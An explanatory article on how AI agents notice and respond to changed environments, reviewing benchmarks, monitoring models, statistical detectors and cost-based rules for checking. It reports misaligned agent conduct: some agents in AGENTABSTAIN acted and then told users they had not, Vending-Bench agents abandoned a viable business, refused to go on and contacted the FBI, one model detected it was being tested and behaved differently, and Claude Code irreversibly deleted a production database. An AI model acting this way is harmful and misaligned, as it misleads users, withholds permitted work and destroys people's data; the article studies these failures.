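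The effect differed widely between models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gained 14.7 points when nothing changed, and GPT-6 Luna gained 6.1. Luna still scored only 41%, so most of its difficulty was in learning a rule in the first place. GPT-6 Sol gained just 0.6, which is puzzling because its performance also fell after the change and didn't fully recover. Sol also explored much less when nothing changed, which may have lowered its score in those runs.

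That difference in exploration is a sign that an agent noticed the change. GPT-6 Sol used about 92 distinct probes per episode when the rule changed and 57 when it didn't, while GPT-6 Luna used about 22 and 21. So GPT-6 Sol responded to the change by investigating, even though it often drew the wrong conclusion, while GPT-6 Luna hardly responded. This agrees with how often each repeated its old account.

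Another set of runs kept the earlier cases in the context, along with the agent's answers and the points those answers earned. This raised the score by an average of 9.4 percentage points for the six models in the main comparison, or 10.3 for all seven. GPT-6 Luna rose from 35% to 52% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 53% to 70%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models are better at using evidence than at collecting it.

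However, the extra evidence did not help the models identify the change. GPT-6 Luna's change recognition stayed at 10%, and GPT-6 Sol's fell from 48% to 44%. A model can choose better actions by comparing a new case with similar recent ones, without working out which part of the rule changed.

Qwen3.8-27B was the only model to do worse with the extra evidence, losing 3.9 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that outdated evidence misled it. If the rule changes after the sixth batch, the 48 old cases can outweigh the eight new ones from the next batch. Qwen3.8-27B also cut its probes from 42 to 17 per episode and almost stopped repeating earlier ones, so it had little new evidence to counter the old cases. Its change recognition fell from 26% to 14%.

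But GPT-6 Luna and Gemma-4-12B hardly repeated any probes either, and each gained about 16 points. At least part of Qwen3.8-27B's decline may have a simpler cause, which is that it left many cases unanswered. The benchmark counts these as wrong but gives them the same credit as a random guess, which could explain why the model's share of exactly right answers fell by 10 points, much more than its score. Its replies were limited to 8,192 tokens, a quarter of the larger models' limit, and it may have run out of room as the context grew.

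### Why more probing was not enough

Models that used more probes tended to score higher. But when Wang and colleagues required a minimum number of probes before every batch, scores did not improve. Across seven models, the average number of probes rose from 43 to 63 per episode, while the average score fell by 1.4 points. GPT-6 Luna tripled its probes and lost 2.8 points, and GPT-6 Sol lost 7.9 points.

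Wang and colleagues infer that the agents chose uninformative probes, though they did not measure this directly. A probe is informative only if competing hypotheses about the rule predict different results. For example, an agent that varies several factors at once may be unable to tell which one changed the result.

The most direct way to detect a change is to repeat an earlier probe. Since the feedback has no noise, any difference in the result proves that the rule has changed. Repeating several probes would be safest, because under some rules a single factor determines the result, and that factor may be the one that stayed the same. An agent could do this before every batch and still have most of its 16 probes left.

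The prompt told agents to avoid redundant probes, such as repeating the same case. That is sensible advice while the rule stays the same, because a repeat can't reveal anything new. But it may help explain why, after the change, GPT-6 Luna repeated less than one earlier probe per episode and GPT-6 Sol repeated only seven.

Most of the stronger models recognized changes better in episodes where they repeated more probes. The rank correlation between repeats and recognition was 0.66 for Qwen3.8-27B and 0.59 for GPT-6 Sol, but only 0.25 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The repeats may not have caused the better recognition, because an agent that already suspects a change has more reason to repeat a probe. Repeating probes also wasn't sufficient for good recognition. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash repeated 16 probes per episode and Gemini-3.8-Flash only 10, yet Gemini-3.8-Flash identified the changes much better.

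Identifying a change does not guarantee better decisions. When Qwen3.8-27B had to probe more, its change recognition rose from 26% to 39%, but its score rose by only one point. To choose between four actions, the agent needs to know that a factor has reversed, how much that factor matters, and how it combines with the others.

### Finding the moment of change

In a simpler test, the agent only has to identify when the change happened. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduced AutumnBench, a set of 43 small grid worlds in which coloured cells move and react according to hidden rules. The agent first explores a world with no goal, and can reset it as often as it likes. It then enters a copy in which one rule will change at some point. The agent has to report the change when it sees it, and pick the step at which the change occurred.

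The correct answer is the first step at which the agent sees something impossible under the original rules. In one world, for instance, a sensor shows the distance to the nearest hidden treasure with random noise of at most one unit, so a reading that was off by two would prove that something had changed.

More than a third of the test's worlds contain some randomness, but an agent that knows the original rules completely always needs only one observation to tell that they have changed. The test leaves out changes that only make a possible event more or less common, such as a tool starting to fail more often, and these are the changes most easily confused with noise.

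An agent gets full marks for naming the correct step or the one before it, and nothing for an earlier answer. For a later answer, write r for the chosen step divided by the correct one. The score is then

1.377 ÷ (1 − r × e^(−r)) − 1.178.

An answer twice as late as the correct one earns 0.71, and one three times as late earns 0.44. The score never falls below about 0.20, however late the answer is.

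In AutumnBench's two other tasks, set in the same worlds, the agent fills in a hidden part of a scene or plans how to reach a goal. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, the paper's 2026 version, compares 517 people with five reasoning models. Warrier and colleagues also tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6.

| Model | Finding the change | Filling in a hidden part | Planning |
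|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 22.2% | 27.9% | 32.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.3% | 25.6% | 14.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 19.8% | 44.2% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.6% | 25.6% | 20.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 9.5% | 30.2% | 34.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 7.7% | 19.5% | 20.9% |

People did better than the models on all three tasks and scored 90.2% overall, but that score somewhat overstates how well a typical person did. About 20 people attempted each problem, and the human score is the 80th percentile of their results, so a problem that only five of the 20 solved would count as fully solved. Each model had a single attempt. With 43 problems, each is worth 2.3 points, so the differences between the top three models on finding the change mean little.

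The models scored very low, considering that even an extremely late answer earns about 20%. An agent could act at random until the change had happened and then name the latest step. In Warrier and colleagues' simulations, random actions triggered the change within 1,000 steps 80% of the time on average, so this method would earn at least 16%. Three of the six models scored lower than that. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 9.5%, which means it earned nothing on more than half of the problems. It may have reported changes too early, failed to trigger them or given up, and the score alone does not show which.

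The other two tasks help show whether a model learned the original rules. Claude Opus 4.6 did much better on both than any of the older models, but no better than o3 at finding the change. This suggests that its difficulty in finding the change did not come only from failing to learn the original rules. The three tasks use different scoring, though, and a model can often plan a route without knowing every rule. Agents in AutumnBench never have to say what the new rule is, so their scores can't show whether an agent noticed the change but misunderstood it.

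Models may also have missed some changes because they had never seen the affected rule at work. While exploring, people triggered 92.5% of the rules that respond to events, compared with 69% to 83% for the five models Warrier and colleagues measured. After a reset, people often repeated nearly the same actions, which would let them see the effect of one small variation. The models' actions before and after a reset had much less in common.

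AutumnBench penalizes some false alarms, because early answers get no credit. But every test contains a change, and agents read in the instructions that one is coming. Nobody knows how often these models would report a change in a world that stayed the same.

One of Claude 4 Sonnet's records suggests how an agent could mistake noise for a change. In a world with a single blue cell, the model pressed the arrow keys and concluded that the left key moved the cell right and the other three moved it left. The cell was apparently moving at random, since it also wandered in the later task when nobody pressed anything. That task was to fill in a hidden part of the scene, so the mistake did not count as a false alarm. If the task had been to look for a change, the model would have seen one in the cell's first random step up or down.

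## What helps an agent notice a change?

Fine-tuning removed most of Qwen3-32B's overreaction, but the training used only series whose rule never changes. Other researchers leave the model's weights alone and instead tell it when a change will come, check its observations for contradictions, have it keep rules that evidence can refute, or run a statistical detector alongside it. Each of these methods can make an agent react sooner, so how often it reacts when nothing has changed also matters.

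### Telling the model the date

Dudley and colleagues tested how much knowing the date of a policy change helps a model forecast infectious diseases, using records from Thailand from 1980 to 2021, when government policy changed several times. They used TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from a table of examples without retraining. Each example was a stretch of 30 observations around a policy change. The model was given all the other stretches in full, including those for other diseases, and repeatedly forecast the next three observations of the stretch being tested. In some versions of the test, an extra column showed how far each observation was from the policy change.

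Giving the model the date reduced the error by about 25% for forecasts made shortly before the change. These forecasts covered the period after the change, and without the date the model continued the old trend. The advantage faded as observations from the new period came in. A date can therefore help before the first surprising observation, when a detector has no data that show the change.

Every version, even the one without a date, had a column showing whether the change would push the numbers up or down. The 25% is therefore what the date added for a model that already had the direction. An agent told only that a calendar service will change at noon has less information.

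In a second test, the model predicted the next day's value of the S&P 500 share index and the federal funds rate, a key American interest rate. Both can move sharply when the Federal Reserve announces its policy. The model had its lowest average error on both series when it was also given the number of business days to or from the nearest announcement. This average covers all days, so it doesn't show whether the improvement came from the days around the announcements.

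Every date in the disease data marked a real policy change, so that test can't show what happens when an announced change has no effect. The financial data is more realistic because the Federal Reserve often leaves interest rates unchanged.

In detection theory, knowing the date of a possible change raises the hazard rate, which is the chance of a change at a given moment, for that date. Suppose one software update in ten breaks the calendar tool, and at ordinary moments the tool breaks on one call in 100. If the first call after an update fails, there is a 47% chance that the tool has broken, compared with 7% after a failure at an ordinary moment. A wrong date would make the agent too suspicious of a chance failure at that moment. An agent can find dates in maintenance notices, release notes and file modification times, but many changes come without any of these.

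### A second model that looks for contradictions

In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026) had one model monitor another for signs that a rule had changed. The main model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, experimented with an imaginary machine that lights up when the right objects are on it. It had to work out which of five objects mattered, and whether any one of those was enough or all of them were needed. After the machine had lit up three times, the rule changed without notice. For example, the machine might need A and B together at first, and then C alone.

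The researchers compared the plain model with two other versions of the agent. The first followed a four-stage plan: test single objects, test combinations, evaluate the hypotheses and verify the answer. The second added four monitors to the plan. Starting at the tenth step, one monitor used a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to read the latest messages and rate from 0 to 10 whether the agent had found a rule that worked for several trials and then stopped working. If the rating was 6 or more, the software sent the agent a message that the rule appeared to have changed, with a suggestion to retest the objects. The other monitors checked for signs that the agent was stuck, that the order of the objects mattered, or that the machine worked only some of the time.

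Alderete and colleagues report that the rule-change monitor caught every change (a sensitivity of 100%) in the 132 episodes where the rule changed and the agent went on to solve the new one. They left out episodes where the agent never solved the new rule. The changes they counted are the easiest to catch, because an agent that finds the new rule has kept testing and has probably written about the contradiction. A monitor that raised an alarm at step ten of every episode might well score close to 100% too.

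The rule changed in 157 episodes and the monitor raised 136 alarms, so it missed at least 21 changes (13%). In most of the missed cases, the agent answered immediately after the change, before it had seen anything that contradicted the old rule.

The reported rate of correct alarms is 97%, because 132 of the 136 alarms came before a correct answer. Alderete and colleagues consider the other four alarms correct too, and attribute the wrong answers to the agent's failure to find the new rule. But the paper classifies two of those four episodes as ones in which the agent answered before it saw any evidence of the change, so these two alarms may have been false. The paper mentions that the monitor does not fire when the rule has not changed, but gives no count of such episodes. It also mentions that an early run suggested a stricter threshold would reduce false alarms.

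The paper concludes that the agent needs the alarm to adapt. However, the plain model, which had no monitor, found the new rule in 79 of the 81 episodes in which it kept experimenting successfully after the change. The table shows how often each version gave the right answer.

| Test | Plain model | With the plan | With the plan and monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule changes after 3 activations | 87% | 77% | 89% |
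| Harder new rule | 70% | 68% | 90% |
| Rule changes after 5 activations | 100% | 90% | 84% |
| Machine works 70% of the time, no change | 77% | 77% | 73% |

The monitors helped most when the new rule was harder and required three objects together. With the plan alone, the agent answered immediately after the change in 28% of episodes. Adding the monitors reduced this to 6%. The plain model did so in 14% of episodes, and its difference from the agent with both the plan and the monitors could be chance. Most of the improvement over the plain model in finding the harder rule came from the plan.

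The third row suggests that the monitors have a drawback. The plain model usually answered before the fifth activation, so the rule never changed and its answer was right. The agent reached the fifth activation in 27 of 50 episodes with the monitors, but in only 9 of 50 with the plan alone. Nothing had changed up to that point, so at least one monitor, though not necessarily the rule-change monitor, was probably prompting extra tests in a stable environment.

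In the last row, the machine is noisy and the rule stays the same. The monitor for chance effects raised an alarm in 77% of these episodes, but the answers were no better. The alarm prompted the agent to repeat its tests without giving it a good method for weighing the results. The wording of the rule-change question is also risky here, because a machine that has just worked three times will still fail on the next try 30% of the time, which could look like a rule that worked and then stopped. The question would be safer if it included the normal failure rate.

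### Rules that evidence can refute

An alarm of this kind doesn't show which assumption has failed. *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that stores its assumptions as separate rules, each specific enough for an observation to contradict. Each rule gives the result of an action under a particular condition. For example, using the blue key on a locked door opens it.

The software proposes a rule when an outcome contradicts the agent's prediction, or when the agent lacks a fact it needs for a decision. The event that prompted the rule does not count as evidence for it. In tasks with several episodes, the agent may rely on a rule only after it has held in at least two episodes and for at least two different sets of objects. This evidence comes from both the agent's ordinary work and experiments it runs. Before each experiment, the software specifies which results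 would support the rule and which would refute it.

When a rule fails, the software first narrows it to the conditions that the remaining evidence supports. If too little evidence remains, the agent can no longer use the rule, and after repeated failures the software retires it. Failures count against a rule, but successes that come from following it don't add to its support. A long record of success therefore can't outweigh new evidence against a rule, much as Page's tally never falls below zero however long a tool has worked.

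Wang and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds, using Claude Haiku 4.5. The agent had 24 steps to open a locked door and lift a box in the next room. A red key matched the door but never worked. The blue key opened it for the first 20 episodes; then, without notice, only the green key did. In two harder versions, the agent also had to learn an unusual but unchanging rule about the door or the box. Each figure in the table comes from 60 episodes.

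| Version | Frozen model, before the switch | Frozen model, after | EvoBelief, before the switch | EvoBelief, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary door | 48% | 50% | 83% | 78% |
| Door needs a second, empty-handed push | 2% | 0% | 78% | 82% |
| Box lifts only with the door shut and hands empty | 0% | 0% | 62% | 95% |

The frozen model is a similar agent whose predictions come only from what the language model learned in training. EvoBelief did far better than it did before and after the switch. The agent used its early episodes largely for experiments, and what it had learned about the box was still true after the switch, so the rise from 62% to 95% doesn't mean the switch was harmless.

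The comparison with the frozen model shows that learning rules helps, but not whether dropping outdated ones does. The frozen model never learned that the blue key worked, so it had no outdated rule to drop, and its results hardly changed at the switch. An agent that learns rules and never drops them would be a better comparison. WorldEvolver, another system that learns from its prediction errors, solved 20% of the ordinary-door episodes before the switch and 27% after it.

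In one sequence, the blue-key rule failed at the first decision of episode 21 and again in episode 22. Two failures in different episodes were enough for the software to discard the evidence from before the switch. The agent succeeded again in episode 24 by experimenting, and in episode 26 an experiment confirmed the replacement rule, for the green key. In the two harder versions, success fell from 79% to 0.4% without experiments.

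### When a correct rule meets a false counterexample

These grid worlds have no noise, so a single well-observed failure refutes a rule. A working tool that fails one call in ten would fail for the second time after 20 calls on average, so an agent that retires rules after two failures would regularly retire correct ones. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that random effects would require statistical tests instead of fixed counts.

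Requiring independent confirmation before the agent trusts a rule also made no clear difference in Wang and colleagues' test. Success was 68% without this requirement, compared with 70% for the full system. The requirement would probably matter more in a noisy environment, where one lucky result could otherwise establish a false rule.

A correct rule can also fail because of something the agent can't see. In another task, the agent had to learn which soil nutrients make a seed grow. The plot also had to contain a seed, but the agent couldn't see whether it did. When nothing grew, an early version of EvoBelief retired a correct nutrient rule. It completed none of its six trial tasks, partly because of this mistake.

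The number of rules an agent retires is a poor measure of how many changes it has detected. EvoBelief retired 70 versions of rules over 90 tasks in ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory whose own rules never change. Many of those versions may have been wrong from the start, in which case EvoBelief was right to drop them. Nobody can calculate a false-alarm rate from this total without knowing which versions were correct.

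### Why a note should keep its evidence

Many agents keep notes in ordinary language without recording the evidence for each one. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) shows how an agent can record a single failure as a firm rule in such notes. The benchmark has 20 text games with unfamiliar rules, which agents must discover over repeated episodes.

In one game, players fuse gems to make more valuable ones. An agent running on Claude Opus 5 used EvoTest, a method that rewrites the agent's instructions between episodes. It tried to fuse jade with opal and got worthless slag. Its later instructions banned all fusion of second- or third-tier gems, although it had tested only that pair. The ban ruled out a combination that would have worked, and the agent's score stayed at 83 for the last three episodes.

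The rules of these games never change, so the ban was a mistake. If an environment did change, a ban that had once been correct could do similar harm, because the agent would never test it again.

Li and colleagues also compared methods that summarize experience with one that keeps the full record of earlier episodes. The full record worked best for the model Kimi K3, whose scores rose by 16.9 points between the early and late episodes, compared with 14.8 for the best summarizing method. But with Claude Opus 5, some summarizing methods did about as well as the full record, and EvoTest had the highest average score despite its mistake with the gems.

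Li and colleagues suggest linking each rule to the interactions behind it, as EvoBelief does. For instance, a later session can't judge how reliable the note "calendar tool A is broken" is. If the note instead records that tool A failed twice within a second, after 50 successes, the agent can see that a brief outage might explain both failures and that one more call would be an easy way to check. A note about a user's preference could similarly include the date and the user's own words.

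### A statistical detector outside the model

A harness handles every tool call and its result, so it could run a change detector without involving the language model. With CUSUM, it would keep a separate tally for each tool and add a warning to the context whenever a tally crossed a threshold. The instruction to Ye's agents to switch after one failure works like such a detector with the lowest possible threshold.

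The run-length method of Adams and MacKay would give the agent an estimate of how serious the problem is, instead of just an alarm. For the earlier example of 50 successes followed by two failures, with a hazard rate of 1 in 100, the full calculation gives about an 80% probability that a change came within the last five calls, and about a 40% chance that the next call succeeds. The harness could put both figures into the agent's context.

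The main advantage of CUSUM over a monitoring model is that an operator can choose the false-alarm rate. A rating of 6 out of 10 from Claude Haiku 4.5 has no known relation to how often the monitor is wrong. A CUSUM threshold guarantees a minimum average time between false alarms, provided the statistical model of a healthy tool is right. Calls that fail together would break this guarantee, so the harness should count several failures during one dropped connection as one observation.

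Pei, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Market Regime Council for Dynamic Credit Assignment in Multi-Agent LLM Decision Systems*, give a financial example of this division of labour. Three language model agents study prices, activity on cryptocurrency networks, and economic news, and each proposes how to divide money among 13 cryptocurrencies. A separate program calculates the state of the market as

score = tanh(return over 30 days ÷ standard deviation of daily returns),

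where tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The program halves the score when the past week clearly contradicts the month. A score above 0.3 means a rising market, a score below −0.3 means a falling one, and anything between means no clear trend. The system gives more weight to the price agent in a rising market and to the economic agent in a falling one. It also adjusts how much of the money to hold in cash.

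In a simulation covering 1,037 days from March 2023 to December 2025, the system earned 440%, while holding all 13 currencies equally earned 280%. Its Sharpe ratio, which divides the average return by how much returns fluctuate, was 1.51, compared with 1.14 for equal holdings. These figures exclude trading costs. With a cost of 0.1% per trade, the ratios were 1.23 and 1.13. The price agent alone had a Sharpe ratio of 1.54 without costs, but its worst loss from a peak was 47.5%, compared with 34.1% for the whole system.

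The score is not the only possible cause of these results, because the system also weights the agents by past performance and applies several rules for limiting losses. One rule sets a minimum holding of Bitcoin when there is no clear trend. Pei and colleagues justify this minimum with returns that match those in the test period, so the test was not fully independent of the design. They acknowledge that they tested only one market over one period, and that real trading would bring further costs.

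Trading profits also don't show how quickly the score responds to a real change or how often it responds to noise. If daily returns were pure noise around zero, the score, by the published formula, would still indicate a rising or falling market on about 93% of days. If the program scales the standard deviation to 30 days, the figure is about 69%. The score would then label the other 31% of days as having no clear trend, the same share that Pei and colleagues report for the real market. The score measures recent momentum, which may be useful for trading, but it is not a reliable sign that the regime has changed.

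### What to watch, and how much change to expect

Someone still has to choose which signal to monitor. A detector that counts error messages will miss a tool that returns half of the requested rows, because the call appears to succeed. A monitor that checks whether an old rule still works will miss a change that leaves the rule intact but makes another option better. For example, an agent's current calendar service won't fail more often when a faster one starts working again.

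Watching more signals would catch more kinds of change but also bring more false alarms. Suppose the harness tracks 20 signals on every call, such as error messages, response times and the number of rows returned. If each signal alone produces one false alarm per 1,000 calls, together they could produce one every 50 calls. Keeping the total at one per 1,000 means raising each threshold by the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3.0. By the delay law, detecting a collapse from 90% to 20% would then take about two more calls, but detecting a decline from 80% to 70% would take over 100 more.

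The expected rate of change is just as hard to set, though the run-length method at least makes the assumed rate explicit. EvoBelief's limit of two failures suited grid worlds with exact feedback and one switch in 40 episodes, but it could be far too low for a noisy tool that rarely breaks.

One session is too short to estimate a low hazard rate, but an operator could pool data from many sessions. If a break occurs once every 1,000 calls, 1,000 sessions of 50 calls would contain about 50 breaks, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 30%. However, if all the sessions use the same service at the same time, many of those breaks will be the same event. The sessions will then contain far fewer than 50 separate events, and the estimate will be much less certain.

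## What should an agent do when it suspects its assumptions no longer hold?

An agent that suspects a change can check whether it has happened, switch to an alternative, or stop and ask the user. These responses call for different amounts of evidence. Looking at a service's status page takes a few seconds, while abandoning a good tool can spoil the rest of a session, so an agent should require much less evidence to check than to switch.

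### When a check pays for itself

Suppose a check costs 1 unit of time or money and an unnoticed change costs 50. If p is the probability that a change has happened, an agent that carries on without checking loses 50 × p on average. Checking is cheaper when 50 × p is more than 1, which means when p is above 2%. In general, an agent should check when

probability of a change > cost of the check ÷ loss the check would prevent.

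For a calendar tool that breaks on one call in 100, a single failure raises the probability that it has broken to about 7%. That is high enough to justify a check but far too low to justify a switch. The table shows the average loss from each response if an unnecessary switch also has a loss of 50 and interrupting the user has a loss of 10. It assumes that the check and the user always give the right answer.

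| Failures in a row | Probability of a break | Carry on | Switch | Ask the user | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.5 | 49.5 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 7% | 3.7 | 46.3 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 39% | 19.6 | 30.4 | 10 | 1 |
| 3 | 84% | 41.9 | 8.1 | 10 | 1 |

Checking whether its assumptions still hold is the agent's best response from the first failure onwards. If it can't check, it should carry on after one failure, ask after two and switch after three. Asking is best after two failures because the agent is then least sure what to do, and wrongly carrying on or wrongly switching would have serious consequences.

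Real checks are less reliable. A check that catches half of all changes prevents half the loss, so the threshold doubles to 4%. Calling the same tool again is a weak check, because a broken tool that still succeeds on 20% of calls will sometimes pass.

An agent can also check too early. Mansoor and colleagues describe systems in which an update takes effect but isn't visible for a while, so an agent that checks immediately sees the old state and may repeat the action. Their software therefore lets a check return "true", "false" or "unknown", and after an "unknown" it waits and checks again. It also checks the content of a result, because an invoice record can exist but lack the amount.

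### Changes that cause no surprises

An agent should recheck tools it has abandoned even when nothing has surprised it, because it learns nothing new about a tool it no longer uses. If someone repairs that tool, a detector that monitors only the replacement can't detect the repair, however low its threshold.

The agent has to try the abandoned tool again from time to time, and the best interval depends on the hazard rate. Write c for the cost of a check, h for the probability of a change at each call, and l for the loss on each call made after an unnoticed change. If the agent checks every n calls, the checks cost c/n per call. A change comes, on average, halfway between two checks and goes unnoticed for about n/2 calls, which adds h × l × n/2 per call. The total is lowest when

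n = √(2c ÷ (h × l)).

With c = 1 and l = 2, an agent should check every 10 calls if the environment changes on one call in 100, and every 100 calls if it changes on one in 10,000. The frequency of checks should therefore rise only with the square root of the hazard rate.

### How bandit algorithms keep looking

Mathematicians study this problem as the *multi-armed bandit*, named after slot machines. UCB, the standard algorithm that lost to most of the thinking models on the drifting slot machines, picks the option with the highest score. For results between 0 and 1, a common version is

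score = average result + √(ln t ÷ 2N),

where t is the number of plays so far and N is how often the algorithm has tried that option. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. For an option with 50 tries, the bonus is 0.26 after 1,000 plays and 0.30 after 10,000, so 9,000 plays of neglect hardly make the option more attractive.

*On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (Garivier and Moulines, 2008) analyses two versions of UCB that forget old plays. Discounted UCB gradually reduces their weight, like the forgetting rule for coin tosses. Sliding-window UCB uses only the most recent plays. In both, an option's play count N shrinks while the algorithm isn't choosing it, so its bonus grows until the algorithm tries it again.

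Choosing the window length involves the same trade-off as choosing the interval between checks. A short window makes the algorithm retry every option often, while a long one keeps outdated results after a change. Garivier and Moulines' formula gives a window of 166 plays for one change per 1,000 plays, and 43 for one change per 100. By their analysis, the shorter window nearly triples the share of plays used for exploration.

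They also prove that an algorithm that explores too little can do badly when the world changes. If it rarely tries an option, there must be long stretches in which it hardly tries it at all, and it would miss an improvement during one of these. Ordinary UCB's regret over T plays grows only as ln T in a world that never changes, but in some changing world it grows at least as fast as T ÷ ln T. No algorithm can guarantee slower growth than √T in both kinds of world. For 10,000 plays, leaving out constants, ln T is about 9, T ÷ ln T is about 1,086 and √T is 100.

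In one simulation, three options initially succeeded 50%, 30% and 40% of the time. After 3,000 plays the third option rose to 90%, and after 5,000 it fell back to 40%. Ordinary UCB found the improvement quickly because its estimate of the third option was still uncertain, but it took a very long time to return to the first option after the drop. If it had chosen the third option throughout the 2,000 good plays, that option's average would need about 8,000 more plays to fall to 50%, the first option's success rate, although UCB's bonus for the neglected option would shorten the wait. The two versions of UCB that forget old results adapted quickly to both changes.

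*Agent57* (2020) describes a program that uses a simplified version of this sliding-window method as it learns to play Atari video games. The program also makes occasional random choices so that it never abandons an option for good.

A language model agent makes far fewer calls in a session than these algorithms assume, so a harness that pools results from many sessions can schedule the retries better. The retries should also be harmless, so an agent can test an abandoned calendar tool by looking up a free slot, but not by sending an invitation. More exploration is not enough by itself, since agents in *AdaExploreBench* gained nothing when they had to probe more.

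### What agents take for granted

The same reasoning applies to an agent's other assumptions. Some cause an error message when they fail, and others fail silently.

| Assumption | A change that causes an error | A change that stays silent | A cheap check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool behaviour | The service rejects the call | The service reports a partial update as complete | Read back the whole result |
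| Data format | A column disappears and the program crashes | "03/04" changes from 3 April to 4 March | Inspect a record with a known value |
| Permissions | An administrator withdraws access | The agent gains access to live data | List current permissions before deleting anything |
| The date | A login token expires | Last year's price list still looks current | Read the system clock |
| The user's goal | The user objects | The user no longer needs the meeting | Confirm before an irreversible step |
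| Conditions during testing | Usually none | Sessions run longer than any test did | Compare the session with the test records |

An agent's assumption about its permissions can fail in both ways. If the agent has lost access, it finds out at the next call, but if it has gained access, it may find out only after deleting something it previously couldn't.

The last assumption, that test results still apply after deployment, is mostly the operator's. A company may approve an agent after testing it in twenty-minute sessions with simulated customers, then let it run all day with real ones. Each call can succeed even as the test results become less relevant to how the agent is used.

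When a change doesn't make calls fail, successful calls are no evidence against it, because they are equally likely with or without the change. The agent then has to rely on scheduled checks, and on extra checks before any step it can't undo, where a wrong assumption would do the most harm.

### Do agents stop when a needed condition is missing?

If an agent discovers that it lacks something it needs and has no alternative, it should stop or ask. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The tasks in each pair differ in a single detail. The agent should complete one, but the other lacks a condition for doing the job properly, so the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. For example, a user wants a briefing based on the approved 2024 version of a policy, but the registry lists the 2025 version as the approved one.

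An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. Like a no-change control, the ordinary jobs reveal agents that stop without a reason.

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest of the 17 models, getting 59.5% and 59.4% of pairs correct. The average was 45.7%. The models handled 81% of the ordinary tasks correctly, but only 59% of the tasks where they should have stopped.

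They did much better when the problem was obvious. On average, they got 56% of pairs right when a necessary tool failed, but 28% when two sources contradicted each other. When a tool failed, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 stopped every time in tasks whose ordinary version they could complete. In tasks where the problem emerged during the work, the agent had already received the crucial information in 74% of the failures and went ahead anyway.

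By the rule for checking, an agent should be more cautious when a mistake would do more damage. Liu and colleagues found little sign of extra care before irreversible steps. The models correctly held back in 58.5% of tasks that involved changing something, such as sending money or deleting files, and in 61.8% of tasks that only required a report. The comparison is rough because the two groups contained different tasks.

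When a user asked to cancel a flight and book a new one with contradictory requirements, seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction. In about 3% of the runs where an agent should have stopped, it carried out the action and then told the user it hadn't. In another 18%, it did nothing harmful but didn't clearly explain that it had stopped.

The benchmark shows that many agents continue even when the evidence is available and takes no statistics to interpret. Each task begins with the condition already missing, and a tool that fails once fails every time, so the benchmark doesn't test whether an agent can tell a lasting failure from bad luck.

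### A false alarm about a vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had language models run a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a fee of $2 a day. The models ordered stock by email and sent a second agent to fill the machine. One model gave up the business because a delivery had not arrived by the morning.

In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet assumed that its order had arrived as soon as the delivery date began, but deliveries could come later in the day. A second agent reported that there was nothing to load. Claude searched for a support team that did not exist and wrongly concluded that ten days without sales would end the simulation. It then announced that the business had closed. When the daily fee continued, it reported the charges to the FBI as theft and refused to go on, although by its own count it still had $476.

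Checking the inventory again later that day would have taken almost no effort and shown that the goods were there. Several other models made the same mistake. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its inventory once, too early, and then sent the supplier increasingly extreme legal threats. Gemini 2.0 Flash also declared its business a failure, but eventually noticed that the delivery email was dated after its attempt to restock. It tried again and made some sales.

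Claude 3.5 Sonnet still had the best average result of all the models, so even a generally capable agent could ruin a run with one unchecked conclusion. Newer models keep such a business going for much longer. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a harder version that covers a full year, GPT-6 Astra ended with an average of $15,515. According to Epoch AI, Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could earn about $63,000. GPT-6 Astra's average doesn't show how often agents still raise false alarms, but an agent that closed its business after 18 days could not have earned close to $15,515.

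A more recent model, Claude Fable 5.2, recognized that it was being tested and recalled details from the paper about the test, the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and suspected that its trading partners were fake. It also placed only small orders, so it missed out on wholesale prices, and it finished twelfth. Its suspicion was correct, since everything was simulated, but the bankruptcy still affected its supplies. An agent that reasoned this way outside a test could dismiss a real change as part of the scenario.

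### A deletion that had been safe earlier

The opposite error destroyed a working database in February 2026. The engineer Alexey Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata, describes it first-hand in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure. Terraform lists everything it manages in a *state file*.

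Grigorev had changed computers and left the state file on the old one, so Terraform found no record of the existing infrastructure and began to build a second copy. He stopped it and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates. While the agent was deleting them, he copied the old state file to the new computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent replaced the current state file with the old one.

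The agent then proposed to delete the remaining duplicates with Terraform's "destroy" command, because Terraform had created them. That command would have removed only what Terraform had just built if the first state file had still been in place. Because the agent had replaced it with the old file, the command ran without an error and removed the live infrastructure of a course platform, including two and a half years of students' work and the automatic backups. Fortune (2026) traces the accident to the setup mistake on the new laptop, but that mistake had only created duplicates. The deletion became dangerous when the agent replaced the file and kept its earlier assumption about what the command would delete.

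Terraform can list what it will delete before it deletes anything. If reading that list takes a minute and a mistake would waste a day, or 1,440 minutes, checking saves time on average whenever the probability of a mistake is above about 0.07%. An agent that had just replaced the state file should have estimated a far higher probability.

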